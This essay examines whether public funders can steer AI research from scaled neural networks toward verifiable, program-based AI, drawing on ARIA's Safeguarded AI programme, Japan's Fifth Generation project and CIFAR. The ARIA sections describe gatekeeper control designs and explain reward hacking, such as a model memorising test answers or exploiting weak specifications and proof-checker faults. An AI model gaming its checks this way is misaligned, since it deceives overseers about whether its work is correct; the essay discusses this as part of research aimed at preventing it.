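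The closest test of the theory is a study of the car industry. In *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (2016), Philippe Aghion, Antoine Dechezleprêtre and colleagues sorted car-industry patents from 80 countries into clean ones, such as those for electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles, and dirty ones for combustion engines. Carmakers sell in different countries and so face different fuel prices, so the researchers could compare firms with one another and not just one decade with the next. Firms that faced higher fuel prices, including tax, produced more clean patents and fewer dirty ones. Firms that already had many patents of one kind tended to produce more of that kind, and firms also tended to produce the kind that nearby inventors were producing.

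So path dependence was real in the car industry, but policy could still change the direction of research. I am more cautious about whether policy could do the same in AI. A driver who buys an efficient car saves money on fuel, and a higher fuel tax increases the saving. A company that buys software with a proof saves nothing comparable unless failures are costly to it or somebody demands the proof. Patents also show what firms worked on, not what people bought.

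### Chips that suit neural networks

AI's equipment is another source of lock-in. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, regardless of its merits.

Neural networks once trailed program-based AI, even though researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s. Training a network takes enormous numbers of simple multiplications, ideally done all at once, but the ordinary processors (CPUs) of the time worked through instructions one by one and had to keep fetching data from memory. Program-based AI had much better tools. Its main languages, LISP and Prolog, suited logical rules, and computer makers built specialised machines for them. Then in the 2000s researchers discovered that graphics chips (GPUs), developed for video games and animation, were very good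 at the multiplications neural networks needed. In 2012 Google used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later another team did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

This story is evidence that hardware matters, and also that lock-in need not be permanent. Program-based AI had the languages, the students and most mainstream research from the 1960s to the mid-1980s, but still lost its lead. However, the change took decades and depended on a market unrelated to AI, so it is a poor model for funders to follow.

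Chips now favour standard neural networks. Hooker's example is capsule networks, an unusual design for recognising images. They run reasonably well on CPUs but very badly on GPUs and Google's AI chips, because chip designers concentrated on the operation that standard neural networks use most. She estimates that a new chip costs $30m to $80m and takes two to three years to develop. Makers need several years of sales to recover that money, so they design for models that already have customers. In *Beyond Moore's Law*, Yazdanbakhsh (2025) worries that chips built around the transformer, the type of network behind most LLMs, could push other approaches aside before anyone knows whether those approaches are better. He also thinks that concentrating on what current machines do well speeds up progress.

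I think the hardware disadvantage matters less for program-based AI than for capsule networks. Checking a proof or searching for a program involves a lot of branching, step-by-step logic, which CPUs handle well, and CPUs are cheap and plentiful. The disadvantage is mostly relative, because specialised chips keep making neural networks cheaper but do little for a theorem prover. If program-based AI did need its own chip, developing one could cost, at the top of Hooker's range, about as much as the whole budget for ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, before anyone had written software for it. Hooker also admits that it is hard to tell how an idea would have done on different hardware, so we can't say how much of neural networks' lead comes from their chips.

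### Where the comparison with clean energy fails

The biggest difference is that money spent on scaling neural networks also helps the competing approach, program-based AI, because LLMs write the code and proofs that it is made of. Acemoglu and colleagues, by contrast, assume that progress in fossil fuels doesn't directly advance renewable energy, which seems fair for a coal turbine and a solar panel.

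A rough calculation suggests how much this could matter. Suppose the leader improves by 10% per period and nobody works on the laggard, but the leader's tools close a tenth of the gap (measured in logarithms) each period. The gap then settles at about 2.6-fold instead of growing for ever, and the subsidy needed to move research falls from 22 times to between three and four times. I made up the figure of a tenth, and the true one could be much smaller or larger.

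Acemoglu and colleagues note, however, that their results hold under such spillovers only if the clean technology can eventually advance without the dirty one. If program-based AI keeps needing better neural networks to write its programs, a policy that took money away from scaling would slow both. A funder would then do better to fund work that uses neural networks to write and prove programs than to fund a replacement for them.

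Substitution also works differently in AI than in energy. Electricity does the same job whether it comes from coal or sunlight, once it is stored and delivered. An explicit program can replace a neural network easily in some control systems but hardly at all in conversation. AI therefore has no single elasticity of substitution (ε), and I don't know of anyone who has estimated it even for one sector.

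In some uses the two are complements. If a neural network writes software and a separate tool verifies it, the verifier soon becomes the bottleneck, and producing more unverified code stops being useful. This is the case in the first row of the table, where research in the lagging technology earns more than research in the leader, so investors should fund it without a subsidy. Private investors are therefore most likely to pay for checked output themselves, out of the four outcomes a shift could mean. The investment in machine-checked mathematics at Harmonic and Axiom is consistent with this but weak evidence for it, because people may want better mathematical AI for reasons unrelated to verification.

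All this depends on buyers wanting proofs. Most developers still make do with review and testing, and as long as their customers accept that, the lack of a verifier doesn't delay anything.

### Could the money move on its own?

Acemoglu and colleagues describe one way for research to change direction without any policy. If a dirty technology depends on a resource that is running out, and the price of that resource rises fast enough compared with improvements in the technology, researchers switch to the clean alternative. Scaling depends on capital, electricity and places to build, and in the autumn of 2026 investors began to worry about the supply of all three.

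Business Standard reports that Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft together lost $900bn in market value in one day at the end of October, after third-quarter results. According to Chittum, Alphabet, Google's parent, had the worst trading day in its history, partly because its AI answers seem to be taking business from its search engine. Free cash flow, which is cash from operations minus capital spending, had turned negative at three of the four companies. Singh's *Is the AI investment boom losing steam?* puts Amazon's deficit for the quarter at nearly $35bn, against a small surplus a year earlier. Phillips's *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (2026) reports that Meta's shares fell even though its earnings looked strong at first glance.

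These companies used to pay for their data centres out of profits, with plenty left over. Globes' *הנתון שמסביר מה מבהיל כל כך את וול סטריט* (2026) reports a Reuters analysis of the same four and Oracle. In the first nine months of 2026, their operations brought in $542.9bn and they invested $556.9bn, the first shortfall in data going back to 2011. They also cut share buybacks by 83%. More of the money now has to come from lenders and new shareholders, who can refuse to provide it.

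American voters added to the worry in November by backing limits on data centres in the midterm elections. Two days later, shares in companies that supply data centres fell sharply, according to *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026). *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts the fall in the S&P 500, a broad index of American shares, at 4.4%. By 25 November the Nasdaq-100, an index dominated by technology companies, was briefly 20% below its October record. CNA's *AI stock rout deepens but damage is limited by afternoon bounce* connects the decline to the election and to debt-financed building, but also mentions new tariffs and rising inflation, so the vote does not explain the whole decline.

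Some borrowers are already paying much more. Reuters' *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout* gives a yield of almost 18% on bonds from CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI computing. In a Bank of America survey that month, 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the big data-centre companies to announce capital spending cuts within six months, and only 16% wanted companies in general to spend more. There are also doubts about the customers. *Hyperscaler-Aktien im Nachthandel* (2026), a German market report, cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50bn in late November, almost 20% below its internal target. Axios had reported nearly $70bn in September, so probably either one figure is wrong or the two measure different things.

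Even so, it is too early to say that money is leaving scaling. Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in the third quarter, and Amazon's rose 39%. Microsoft, the only one of the four companies with positive free cash flow, told analysts that demand still exceeded what it could supply, and its shares rose. It also sold $25bn of bonds, for which investors placed about $115bn of orders. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) reports that none of 180 technology executives surveyed at large American companies planned to cut their AI budget, though they answered between May and July, before the sell-off. Much future spending is also already under contract. Singh puts Meta's commitments at $825bn and Alphabet's at more than $1tn.

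So far investors seem to be asking which companies can make scaling profitable. They complain about costs, debt and returns, but they don't propose switching to another kind of AI. For scarcity to push research away from neural networks, costs would also have to rise faster than the technology improves. If the computing power needed for a given performance keeps halving every eight months, the price of computing could double in a year and that performance would still cost almost 30% less.

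If costs did rise faster than that, neural networks that need less computing or data would probably benefit first, because they are the closest substitutes for today's models. Program-based AI could even lose funding. A crash that made investors expect less from AI in general would lower the return to research in both approaches and might leave the ratio between the two returns unchanged.

A long slump could still help public funders. Researchers would be easier to hire, and computing in unused data centres might be cheap to rent, though that would make neural networks cheaper too. More importantly, the leading technology would improve more slowly. In the model, the rival catches up while the leader stands still, and a shortage of capital could come much closer to halting the leader than a research grant could.

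## Why did ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme change course?

The leading technology kept advancing while ARIA's programme was under way. The agency launched Safeguarded AI in 2024 to show that powerful AI could work under mathematical guarantees. In November 2025 it dropped a planned £18m award for machine learning because the industry seemed likely to produce many of the same capabilities anyway. Six months later it said that the international agreement it had hoped to encourage had also become less likely.

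### The plan of 2024

David Dalrymple, the programme's first director, set out the original plan in a thesis for ARIA. As in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, he objected that tests cannot show a model to be safe, not least because users can connect it to software that calls it repeatedly in ways no tester tried. He wanted a guarantee of this form instead:

for every C in I, P(the system does something unsafe, starting from C) ≤ p,

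where I is an infinite set of starting conditions and p is a small limit. For a power grid, I might contain every combination of supply and demand within some range.

In one of his examples, p is one in 10,000, and a harm counts only if the victim would have escaped it if the AI had done nothing. A controller that never does anything passes easily, so developers also have to specify what counts as success at the task.

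The programme planned to use frontier models, the most capable neural networks available, for most of the work. Some would help engineers write a mathematical model of the grid and its safety specification, and others would search for proofs. Another, trained to be easier to verify, would become the controller. People would audit the mathematical model and the specification, and a small conventional program would check the proofs, so nobody would have to trust the networks that wrote them.

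Dalrymple also described a version that requires no advance proof about the main control network. Before each action, a fast checker determines whether a simple backup controller could return the system to safety afterwards. If it couldn't, or if the checker runs out of time, the backup takes over. The system starts in a state the backup can handle, and every permitted action leaves it in another such state. The system should therefore stay recoverable however badly the main network behaves, provided the model of the system is right.

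This plan uses neural networks at nearly every stage, so ARIA never tried to replace them. Dalrymple rejected early AI researchers' hope that people could write down a machine's knowledge of the world by hand. He cited *The Bitter Lesson*, in which the AI researcher Richard Sutton argues for building in only general methods that can discover such knowledge. People in ARIA's programme would design a language for describing the world, and AI would help write the descriptions.

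Dalrymple's larger aim was to persuade governments and companies, through a convincing demonstration, to use frontier AI only behind a gatekeeper. He thought such an agreement could hold if, within 15 years, AI confined in this way made the world safe enough to release unconstrained AI, and if in the meantime it provided more than 5% of the economic value that unconstrained AI would. Near that lower limit, competitors would be giving up almost 95% of the value for up to 15 years, which is a lot to ask even if a simplified model of their incentives predicts that they would agree.

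### How ARIA divided the money

Dalrymple gave each part of the programme an objection to answer. The tooling teams had to show that people can specify safety in the real world. The machine-learning team had to show that a provably safe controller could perform better than an uncertified one. The applications teams had to show that someone would use such a system when they could buy ordinary AI instead.

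ARIA chose 22 theory projects to define the languages for models, specifications and proofs. One of them, on the mathematics of probability, received £682,000, according to the University of Oxford. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists a total of £14.2m for the software infrastructure and the interfaces for human reviewers. The machine-learning award was larger, at £18m, and ARIA intended to give all of it to a single non-profit organisation.

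| Part of the programme | Published sum | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | £682,000 for one of the 22 projects | Continued |
| Infrastructure and interfaces | £14.2m for three to six teams | Continued with wider aims |
| Machine learning | £18m for one organisation | ARIA cancelled it and moved the money to tooling |
| Applications | £20m offered in 2026, £22m awarded | ARIA replaced a planned round on physical systems with one on cybersecurity |

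Some of these sums probably overlap. If all £18m went to tooling on top of the original £14.2m, the £22m for applications would leave less than £5m of the £59m for the 22 theory projects, the first round of applications and everything else.

Under the 2024 plan, the tools would be open source, partly so that rivals could one day check proofs about each other's systems. The machine-learning work would stay secret because Dalrymple thought it would make AI less prone to accidents but also easier to misuse. ARIA later cancelled the award for the machine-learning work, the only part of the programme it had planned to keep secret.

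### The cancelled award

ARIA had offered to fund up to five teams for three and a half months to write full proposals for the £18m. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (28 November 2025), Dalrymple said he told colleagues close to the deadline that he would more likely than not choose none of the applicants. ARIA's chief technology officer asked whether they could just stop the selection, and the chief executive agreed.

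Dalrymple's reason was that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. Measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, had also exceeded his expectations. He now thought many of the capabilities he had wanted a dedicated team to develop would arrive soon "by default".

For software, the evidence supports him. ARIA cites a benchmark of 12,504 specifications for which LLMs had to write a program and a proof. Models with no special preparation succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language designed for verified programs; 44% of those in a system for the Rust language; and 27% of those in Lean, a language widely used for mathematical proofs.

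But the cancelled team was supposed to do more than prove things about code. It also had to model physical systems, prove limits on the probability of an accident, and train controllers that are easy to verify. Success at proving things about code is only weak evidence that those abilities will arrive without public money. Laboratories can sell a model that writes better software, but they have much less reason to make the network easier to verify. By cancelling the award, ARIA also gave up its most direct test of how much performance, if any, a controller loses by being provably safe, which is the safety tax that matters most to buyers.

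Recruitment may also have been a problem. In 2024 Dalrymple said he was still trying to work out whether Britain could attract strong enough teams for this part of the programme. The winner needed excellent researchers, very good security and a board devoted to the public benefit. At the rate Anthropic was spending in early 2026, £18m would pay for about 17 hours of its research computing. Dalrymple didn't blame the applicants, though, and said only that the work had become less valuable.

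### From power grids to cybersecurity

ARIA next reconsidered the applications. In 2025 it had backed nine teams, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). For one of the application projects, a team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 pharmaceutical supply chain workers and built mathematical models of those chains. ARIA let the existing projects finish but dropped the larger round that would have put such systems into use.

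ARIA gave a different reason this time. The applications were meant to demonstrate a much safer way to offer powerful AI than a general-purpose chatbot, which made sense while developers might still decide to keep the most dangerous models off the open market. ARIA concluded from events that they would not. A faster proof-writing model could replace the cancelled machine-learning team, but it could not make developers hold back dangerous models.

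By May 2026 Dalrymple had become an adviser, and the programme's director was Nora Ammann, who had helped run it since before its launch. In her new thesis for ARIA, she moved the £18m to tooling and said that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. The programme would now try to make society more resilient by helping people build software and machines that are hard to attack or break. ARIA kept the goal of checked output but gave up most of its hope that everyone would have to use it.

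The tools are ambitious. One is a shared database for AI agents. It can reject new claims that come without a proof, let many agents work on their own copies at once, and keep their failed attempts as well as their successes. Another tool stores certificates, compact evidence that is hard to find but easy to check. Suppose a controller halves a power grid's deviation x from its target frequency every second. The function V(x) = x² is a certificate that the grid settles at its target, because one second later its value is x²/4, which is less than x² for every x except zero. A checker needs to verify only that inequality, however long the grid runs. If the controller is a neural network, people may be unable to write such a function by hand, but another network can sometimes learn one.

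Ammann still wants to extend the work to power grids, medical devices and scientific models. She started with cybersecurity because the need was urgent and because DARPA's HACMS project had already shown that verified software could withstand expert attackers. Kathleen Fisher, who had led HACMS, became ARIA's chief executive in February 2026. Her appointment may have helped the case for cybersecurity, but Dalrymple was already proposing a verified firewall before she arrived.

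### What the new money buys

On 20 May 2026 ARIA offered £20m to teams that would build secure software and prove its most important properties. It planned to fund three to six teams at about £2.5m to £3.5m each, plus one independent red team at £2m to £3m. The builders spend six weeks writing software and proving its properties, the red team spends a week trying to break it, and the builders then have a week to study the results and choose a harder target. The work runs until the end of November 2027.

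In cybersecurity, ARIA argues that attackers succeed by pushing a program into a state its designers never intended, so a proof that rules out every such state would leave them nothing to exploit. ARIA applies this only to attacks that work purely by sending data to running code, which it estimates account for 30% to 40% of the cost of cyberattacks. Proofs about source code don't stop an employee from giving away a password. They also don't rule out flaws in the hardware or in the compiler, which can turn a correct program into a faulty one.

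AI is compulsory in practice, because ARIA told applicants that proposals without it at their centre were unlikely to succeed. SOTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* invites teams to use whatever AI and tools they can get. ARIA expects each team to employ only two to four people and to spend up to £200,000 on computing in each eight-week cycle. There is time for about seven cycles, so computing could take £1.4m of a £3m award. Much of that would presumably go to the companies that scale neural networks, for access to their models.

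By mid-October ARIA had chosen eight projects to share £22m, slightly more than it first offered. According to ARIA, their aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The call remains open, with quarterly reviews, so more awards may follow.

The plan includes getting this software into use. Teams must publish their specifications and proofs. If a team hasn't taken steps towards selling or deploying a verified system within a year of finishing, ARIA can transfer the commercial rights or require the team to release the code. These rules give teams a reason to look for users, but they can't make anyone choose the verified version.

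### Overtaken, or out of the way?

The cancellation is the clearest sign that the industry overtook a small funder. ARIA had planned to spend £18m adapting frontier models, but the companies that make them were improving them faster than Dalrymple had allowed for. Any funder who pays for a modest improvement to the leading technology takes this risk, because the next general model may include the improvement. The theory and tooling projects kept the same contracts and objectives.

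ARIA gives a more flattering account of what it did next, saying it moved to work that industry would not supply. This is most convincing for the theory, because a common language for systems that mix software, physical motion and uncertainty would help many people a little, and no single company would capture much of the benefit. It is less convincing for the proof tools, since Harmonic, Axiom and Sequent have all found investors for AI that writes proofs, and better coding models should make such tools cheaper for anyone to build. If AI gets good at writing proofs without ARIA's help, some of the surrounding software may also get built without it. Google, which develops Android, could easily afford to verify more of it. Public money makes sense there if Google would otherwise leave the work undone, but not if ARIA is only paying for work that Google would have done later.

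In the November interview, Dalrymple said the tools' third purpose was to influence the laboratories themselves. He said that AI companies are eager for hard new tasks to train their models on, and that ARIA could supply these with its open-source toolkit. Laboratories often train a model to write code by rewarding it when the code passes a set of tests. A model asked to write a program that sorts lists can cheat by memorising the answers for the test lists. This is called reward hacking, and a proof checker makes it much harder because the program has to be correct for every list.

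The reward is still only as good as the specification. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list earns the full reward. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. A fault in the proof checker would give the model another way to earn the reward without writing a correct program. ARIA expects AI to find such faults, so it included proof checkers among the software it would pay teams to verify.

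A more basic objection to this strategy is that useful training tasks help laboratories build more capable models. If ARIA's tasks make a large difference, a public safety programme will be speeding up the technology whose dangers it was set up to reduce, but if they make little difference, ARIA will have little influence. The best answer is that the tasks could change what models are good at without adding much to their overall ability, by directing training towards proofs and away from code that merely passes tests. Whether they do is an empirical question. The 2026 thesis puts less weight on the idea than Dalrymple did, and names laboratories as one of several groups that might build on the toolkit.

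Being overtaken explains why ARIA cancelled the award, and the other two accounts explain what it hoped to do with the money. All three could be true, but they lead to different predictions about who will use the tools.

### What would count as influence on the laboratories?

It would be good evidence of ARIA's influence if a laboratory said it had trained a model on ARIA's tasks, or paid engineers to keep improving the toolkit after ARIA's funding ends in 2027. Downloads would be poor evidence, because a laboratory can try an open-source tool for an afternoon, or add ARIA's tasks to the many tests it runs on each new model, without changing how it trains its models.

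Even then, improvement alone would not show that ARIA had caused it, because models are getting better at proofs everywhere. Comparing two similar laboratories would help. Suppose one trains on the tasks and its success rate at proving new programs correct rises from 20% to 60%, while the other doesn't use them and rises from 20% to 50%. ARIA could then take credit for about ten percentage points of the gain, and the other thirty would have happened anyway. The test programs should be in several proof languages, since a model that improved only in ARIA's own language would have learned little of general use.

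If the laboratories instead build their own equivalents first, and ARIA's grant-holders start using those, the industry will have overtaken ARIA's tooling as well. Whatever the laboratories do, the claim that ARIA is filling a gap would gain support if water companies, telephone networks or the maintainers of widely used software adopted the verified components and had no comparable alternative.

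None of this would produce the agreement Dalrymple wanted in 2024. A laboratory could train on every task ARIA publishes and keep selling its most powerful model without a gatekeeper. Using a gatekeeper would mean blocking actions that lack a proof, even when customers complained or a competitor's unchecked model worked faster.

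## Have research grants made an unfashionable approach win?

ARIA changed course within two years, which is too soon to show whether grants can revive an approach that industry has passed over. Two older programmes ran for much longer. From 1982 to 1992 Japan's government spent ¥54.15bn on a form of program-based AI, but the computer industry chose a different approach. A Canadian research charity spent far less on neural networks when few others would fund them, and neural networks now lead the field. The grants helped, but neural networks also needed chips and data that the charity did not help produce.

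### Japan's bet on logic

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry set up the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project to leapfrog Western computing. A new institute, ICOT, ran it with staff on loan from the computer manufacturers that belonged to it. ICOT's *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project* explains the founding idea, which was that future computers would mainly draw logical conclusions from stored knowledge. ICOT therefore chose logic programming, in which a person writes down facts and rules and the machine works out what follows. In Prolog, the best-known language of this kind, a tiny program looks like this:

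```
parent(ann, bob).
parent(bob, cara).
grandparent(X, Z) :- parent(X, Y), parent(Y, Z).
```

The last line means that X is Z's grandparent if X is the parent of some Y who is the parent of Z. To find Ann's grandchildren, the machine applies that rule, finds that Ann is Bob's parent, and then that Bob is Cara's parent. Each step is one logical inference, so the answer takes three, and a person can follow all of them. The work is also easy to divide among processors. If Ann had four children, four processors could each look up one child's children.

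ICOT delivered much of the engineering it had promised. It built single-processor "inference machines", then parallel ones, and a language called KL1 for programming the parallel machines. The hardware tagged each piece of data with its type, which saves time when a program handles symbols and lists more than numbers. Edward Feigenbaum, an American pioneer of program-based AI, and his colleagues later evaluated the results and reported a speed of 150 million logical inferences a second, within the range ICOT had planned. They also thought KL1 was an excellent system.

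Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, converts the project's ¥54.15bn to $416.54m and puts its staff at around 100 young engineers. If the number stayed near 100 for ten years, the project cost over $400,000 per engineer per year, so much of the money presumably went on building machines.

### How ordinary computers overtook it

The manufacturers had helped to run the project but didn't want its products. Feigenbaum and his colleagues say customers had no reason to buy the machines because ICOT's applications never got past demonstrations. They also blame ICOT's decision to base everything on a style of programming that few people used.

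The hardware had a further problem. Tick (1992), in *ICOT Evaluation Report*, notes that most foreign assessors called the project's vision a great success and its lack of commercially competitive machines the main failure. Makers of ordinary microprocessors were improving them every year, and Tick accepts that critics could call it naive to try to jump over them. Some simple arithmetic shows the difficulty. If a special machine starts out k times as fast as an ordinary one, and ordinary machines double in speed every d years, its lead lasts

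d × log₂ k years.

If ordinary machines double in speed every year and a half, a tenfold lead lasts five years. If the special machine takes four years to design and build, its maker has one year to sell it before ordinary machines catch up. Over a ten-year project, ordinary machines become about a hundred times faster. These figures are illustrative, not measurements of ICOT's machines, but they show why a large head start may not be enough.

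Tick also thought ordinary designs were easier to sell because their gains translated more directly into arithmetic operations per second, a standard measure of speed. A company that ran its payroll in a conventional language would learn little from a count of logical inferences.

There is some reason to doubt that special hardware was what held logic programming back. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, praised logic as an efficient framework for designing machines and software together, but logic programming remained a minority choice even after it no longer needed special machines. KubeDojo's *The Japanese Threat* recounts that a two-year follow-on project began in 1993, that a new version of KL1 ran on ordinary Unix computers, and that ICOT gave its software away. This wasn't a clean test of whether hardware had been the problem, because the manufacturers had already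 lost interest and ICOT closed in March 1995.

### What was left of the project

Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan* reprints a June 1992 *New York Times* report that lists the training of hundreds or perhaps thousands of engineers as a benefit. That is many more than Ishikawa's 100, though companies may have rotated people through the institute, and the newspaper may have counted engineers who worked on the project elsewhere.

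Tick thought the project's real success was in developing people. ICOT brought together engineers from rival companies, gave them email when few Japanese firms used it, and produced an unusual number of PhDs and several professors. He proposed a permanent computer science institute that could do the same without having to deliver advanced products by a deadline. He admitted that he had not substantiated these opinions, and he was not a neutral judge, since he had spent a year at ICOT as a visiting researcher and collaborated with its staff for longer.

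For some years, the Japanese government's bet on program-based AI also led others abroad to spend more on advanced computing. According to the *New York Times* report, American companies formed a research consortium in Texas in response, and the Defense Department began a large programme on intelligent systems, partly to meet the Japanese challenge. But fear of Japan was a temporary motive, and it could not give companies a product that customers wanted.

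### Canada's cheaper bet

The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) brings together researchers who mostly have posts at universities. It began supporting Geoffrey Hinton, one of the main developers of neural networks, in 1987 (Sandusky, 2024, *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics*). Hinton has said he moved to Canada that year partly because CIFAR offered him a fellowship. Canada's public research council for science and engineering also funded him.

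In 2004 Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others persuaded CIFAR to start a programme called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception. Its stated aim was to find out how the brain learns to interpret what it sees, and to build machines that learn in similar ways. Hinton led it for about ten years. Members included Yann LeCun, who later shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Hinton and Bengio. The programme's summer school, which started in 2005 with 28 places, has since taught more than 2,700 people.

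Sandusky gives no figure for the programme's cost, and unofficial accounts range from about C$1m to about C$10m a year. The lower figure seems more plausible because the programme's members already had salaries and laboratories. Over ten years, the lower figure comes to about 2% of what Japan spent and the higher figure to less than a quarter, without adjusting for inflation.

Sandusky was writing for CIFAR in praise of its own prize-winner, so her account naturally gives the charity a large role. The result that changed most people's minds came in 2012, when Hinton and two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a neural network in the ImageNet contest. Contestants sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, with five guesses per photograph. The Toronto network's five guesses were all wrong for 15.3% of the photographs, compared with 26.2% for the best rival entry.

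The students had trained the network for five or six days on two graphics cards, using about 1.2 million labelled photographs. Fei-Fei Li's group in the United States had led the collection and labelling of the photographs, and gamers had paid for most of the chips' development.

### How much credit do the grants deserve?

Credit for the 2012 result cannot sensibly be divided into percentages. If the result needed trained researchers, fast chips and a million labelled photographs, then losing any one of them would have prevented it, and each could be given full credit. It is more useful to ask how much later neural networks would have taken off without CIFAR.

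Without CIFAR's grants, the 2012 ImageNet breakthrough might not have been delayed for long. CIFAR had been supporting Hinton for 25 years by then, and most of the necessary algorithms were about as old. If grants had been enough, the breakthrough should have come much earlier. Other groups were also close behind or, in some respects, ahead. In 2011 Jürgen Schmidhuber's group in Switzerland, which was not part of CIFAR's programme, used graphics chips to train a network that beat people at recognising traffic signs. That contest was narrower than ImageNet and convinced fewer people, but it suggests that another group would have made a similar breakthrough within a few years.

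CIFAR had a clearer effect on who was ready to work on neural networks and where they worked. It helped to bring Hinton to Toronto, kept scattered researchers in touch and taught newcomers an approach most departments neglected. Japan's project had done many of the same things for logic programming, but only the engineers trained in neural networks later got the chips and data that made their skills valuable.

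A funder can't know when such help will arrive, which is a good argument for keeping support cheap. If the missing ingredient has a 5% chance of turning up each year, the average wait is 20 years. A funder spending C$1m a year would spend C$20m on average before it came, while one spending the Fifth Generation's $42m a year would spend over $830m. A cheap programme can keep going through many years without success, but it can also go on supporting an idea that will never work, and this calculation doesn't help a funder tell whether an idea is slow to succeed or will never work.

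### Conditions that differed

| Condition | Fifth Generation | CIFAR and neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Length of support | Ten years, then a two-year follow-on | 25 years for Hinton before the 2012 result, the last eight with a dedicated programme |
| Special hardware | ICOT designed its own machines | Researchers used ordinary computers, then gaming chips |
| Performance breakthrough | ICOT met its speed target, but customers saw no useful applications | A neural network won a public contest by a wide margin |
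| Takeover by industry | Manufacturers ran the project but dropped its products | Google bought Hinton's start-up in 2013 |

The last row is the most surprising. Japanese companies took part in the Fifth Generation project from the start, whereas CIFAR's programme was mostly academics. But to adopt the project's work, companies had to buy or build unfamiliar machines and retrain programmers. Google could buy a start-up made up of Hinton and his two students, run the same methods on chips anyone could order, and apply them to photographs it already had. Early involvement by industry evidently matters less than how much a company has to change to use the result.

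The ImageNet contest mattered for a similar reason. It let people who disliked neural networks compare them with their own methods on the same photographs. ICOT had no equivalent, because only people building logic machines would try to maximise its headline measure.

Program-based AI runs well on ordinary processors, so the length of funding is a greater worry than hardware. DARPA funded ANSR for four years, and CLARA's awards last two. If program-based AI needs an outside advance, as neural networks did, grants that short will probably end before it comes. LLMs that write proofs may already be that advance, but they would lead to checked output rather than a replacement for neural networks.

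Two cases can't establish how often such grants succeed. Even in a random sample of two, the chance of one success and one failure is 2p(1 − p), where p is the true success rate. This is 50% if half of all such programmes succeed and still 18% if only a tenth do. These two cases are famous because one failed and the other succeeded, so they give no information about the rate. A fair estimate would need a list of every unfashionable approach that funders backed, including the forgotten ones.

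The comparison is also weak because the two programmes differed in too many ways at once. Perhaps neural networks won because they were the better approach, and would have survived a badly designed programme, while logic programming would have failed even under a good one. Every row of the table could be correct and the choice of approach could still have mattered most.

### China's other routes

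China is now the largest test of whether a state can sustain several approaches at once. In *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025) argue that Western companies have concentrated on LLMs at the expense of other research, while China funds both LLMs and alternatives.

The clearest dissenter is the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI). Peking University's *Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes it as a non-profit supported by the city government and the science ministry. Its director, Zhu Songchun, formerly worked at the University of California, Los Angeles. CSET reports that BIGAI has chosen not to build very large language models and instead looks for ways for AI to learn many tasks from little data. Zhu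 compares progress with large language models to climbing Everest when the goal is to reach the moon.

He wants an AI with an explicit structure for thinking and a set of values that leads it to choose its own tasks. *Framework, Prototype, Definition and Benchmark*, the ICLR abstract of a talk he gave, describes an early version called TongTong, a simulated little girl who lives and learns in a virtual world. This is closer to program-based AI than an LLM is, because the designers specify the parts and the values. But they offer no proof that the values produce acceptable behaviour. Hannas and colleagues also suspect that the Chinese government likes the idea because LLMs are hard to censor. A system with inspectable values is easier to control, which benefits whoever inspects them.

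The same institute has links to a much larger experiment in Wuhan. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) describes a "social simulator" that models the behaviour of millions of people so that officials can test decisions and monitor the movement of crowds. The simulator's designers hope that AI will become more general by learning from a whole city. But Wuhan's other main research group, from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, is building a large neural network with a claimed 100 billion weights, and large models still receive a significant part of China's AI investment.

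Most of the other alternatives are further from program-based AI. Some researchers study networks that imitate the brain's electrical pulses, but these are still neural networks. The government has put more emphasis on embodied AI, meaning systems that learn by acting through a robot or in a simulation. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) traces its rise from a Beijing policy notice in 2023 to the national government's list of priority technologies in 2025. The city alone wants 10,000 robots in use and an industry worth 100bn yuan ($13.8bn) by 2027. The 100bn yuan is a target for the industry's size, not a research grant, so it shouldn't be compared with the Fifth Generation's budget. The industry ministry has also called for robot "brains" built on large AI models, so money spent this way will add to the demand for neural networks.

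CSET has sound but limited evidence that Chinese scientists are looking for alternatives to LLMs. Besides citing public statements, Hannas and colleagues searched for Chinese research that mentioned both LLMs and general AI, kept 63 papers and picked out 24 that addressed the weaknesses of LLMs. But several of the 24 are about better ways to prompt or adapt LLMs, and a search of this kind can't show what share of Chinese research or money goes to alternatives.

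Hannas and colleagues suggest that China could repeat its success with solar panels, where state support and mass production gave it at least 75% of world output. The comparison seems weak because solar panels already worked when China decided to dominate the market, and everyone agreed on how to measure their cost and efficiency. Factories could then make them cheaper by making more. That resembles the scaling of neural networks much more than BIGAI's search for a design that works. To draw companies away from LLMs, BIGAI would need something like the ImageNet result, and its simulated child does not yet amount to one.

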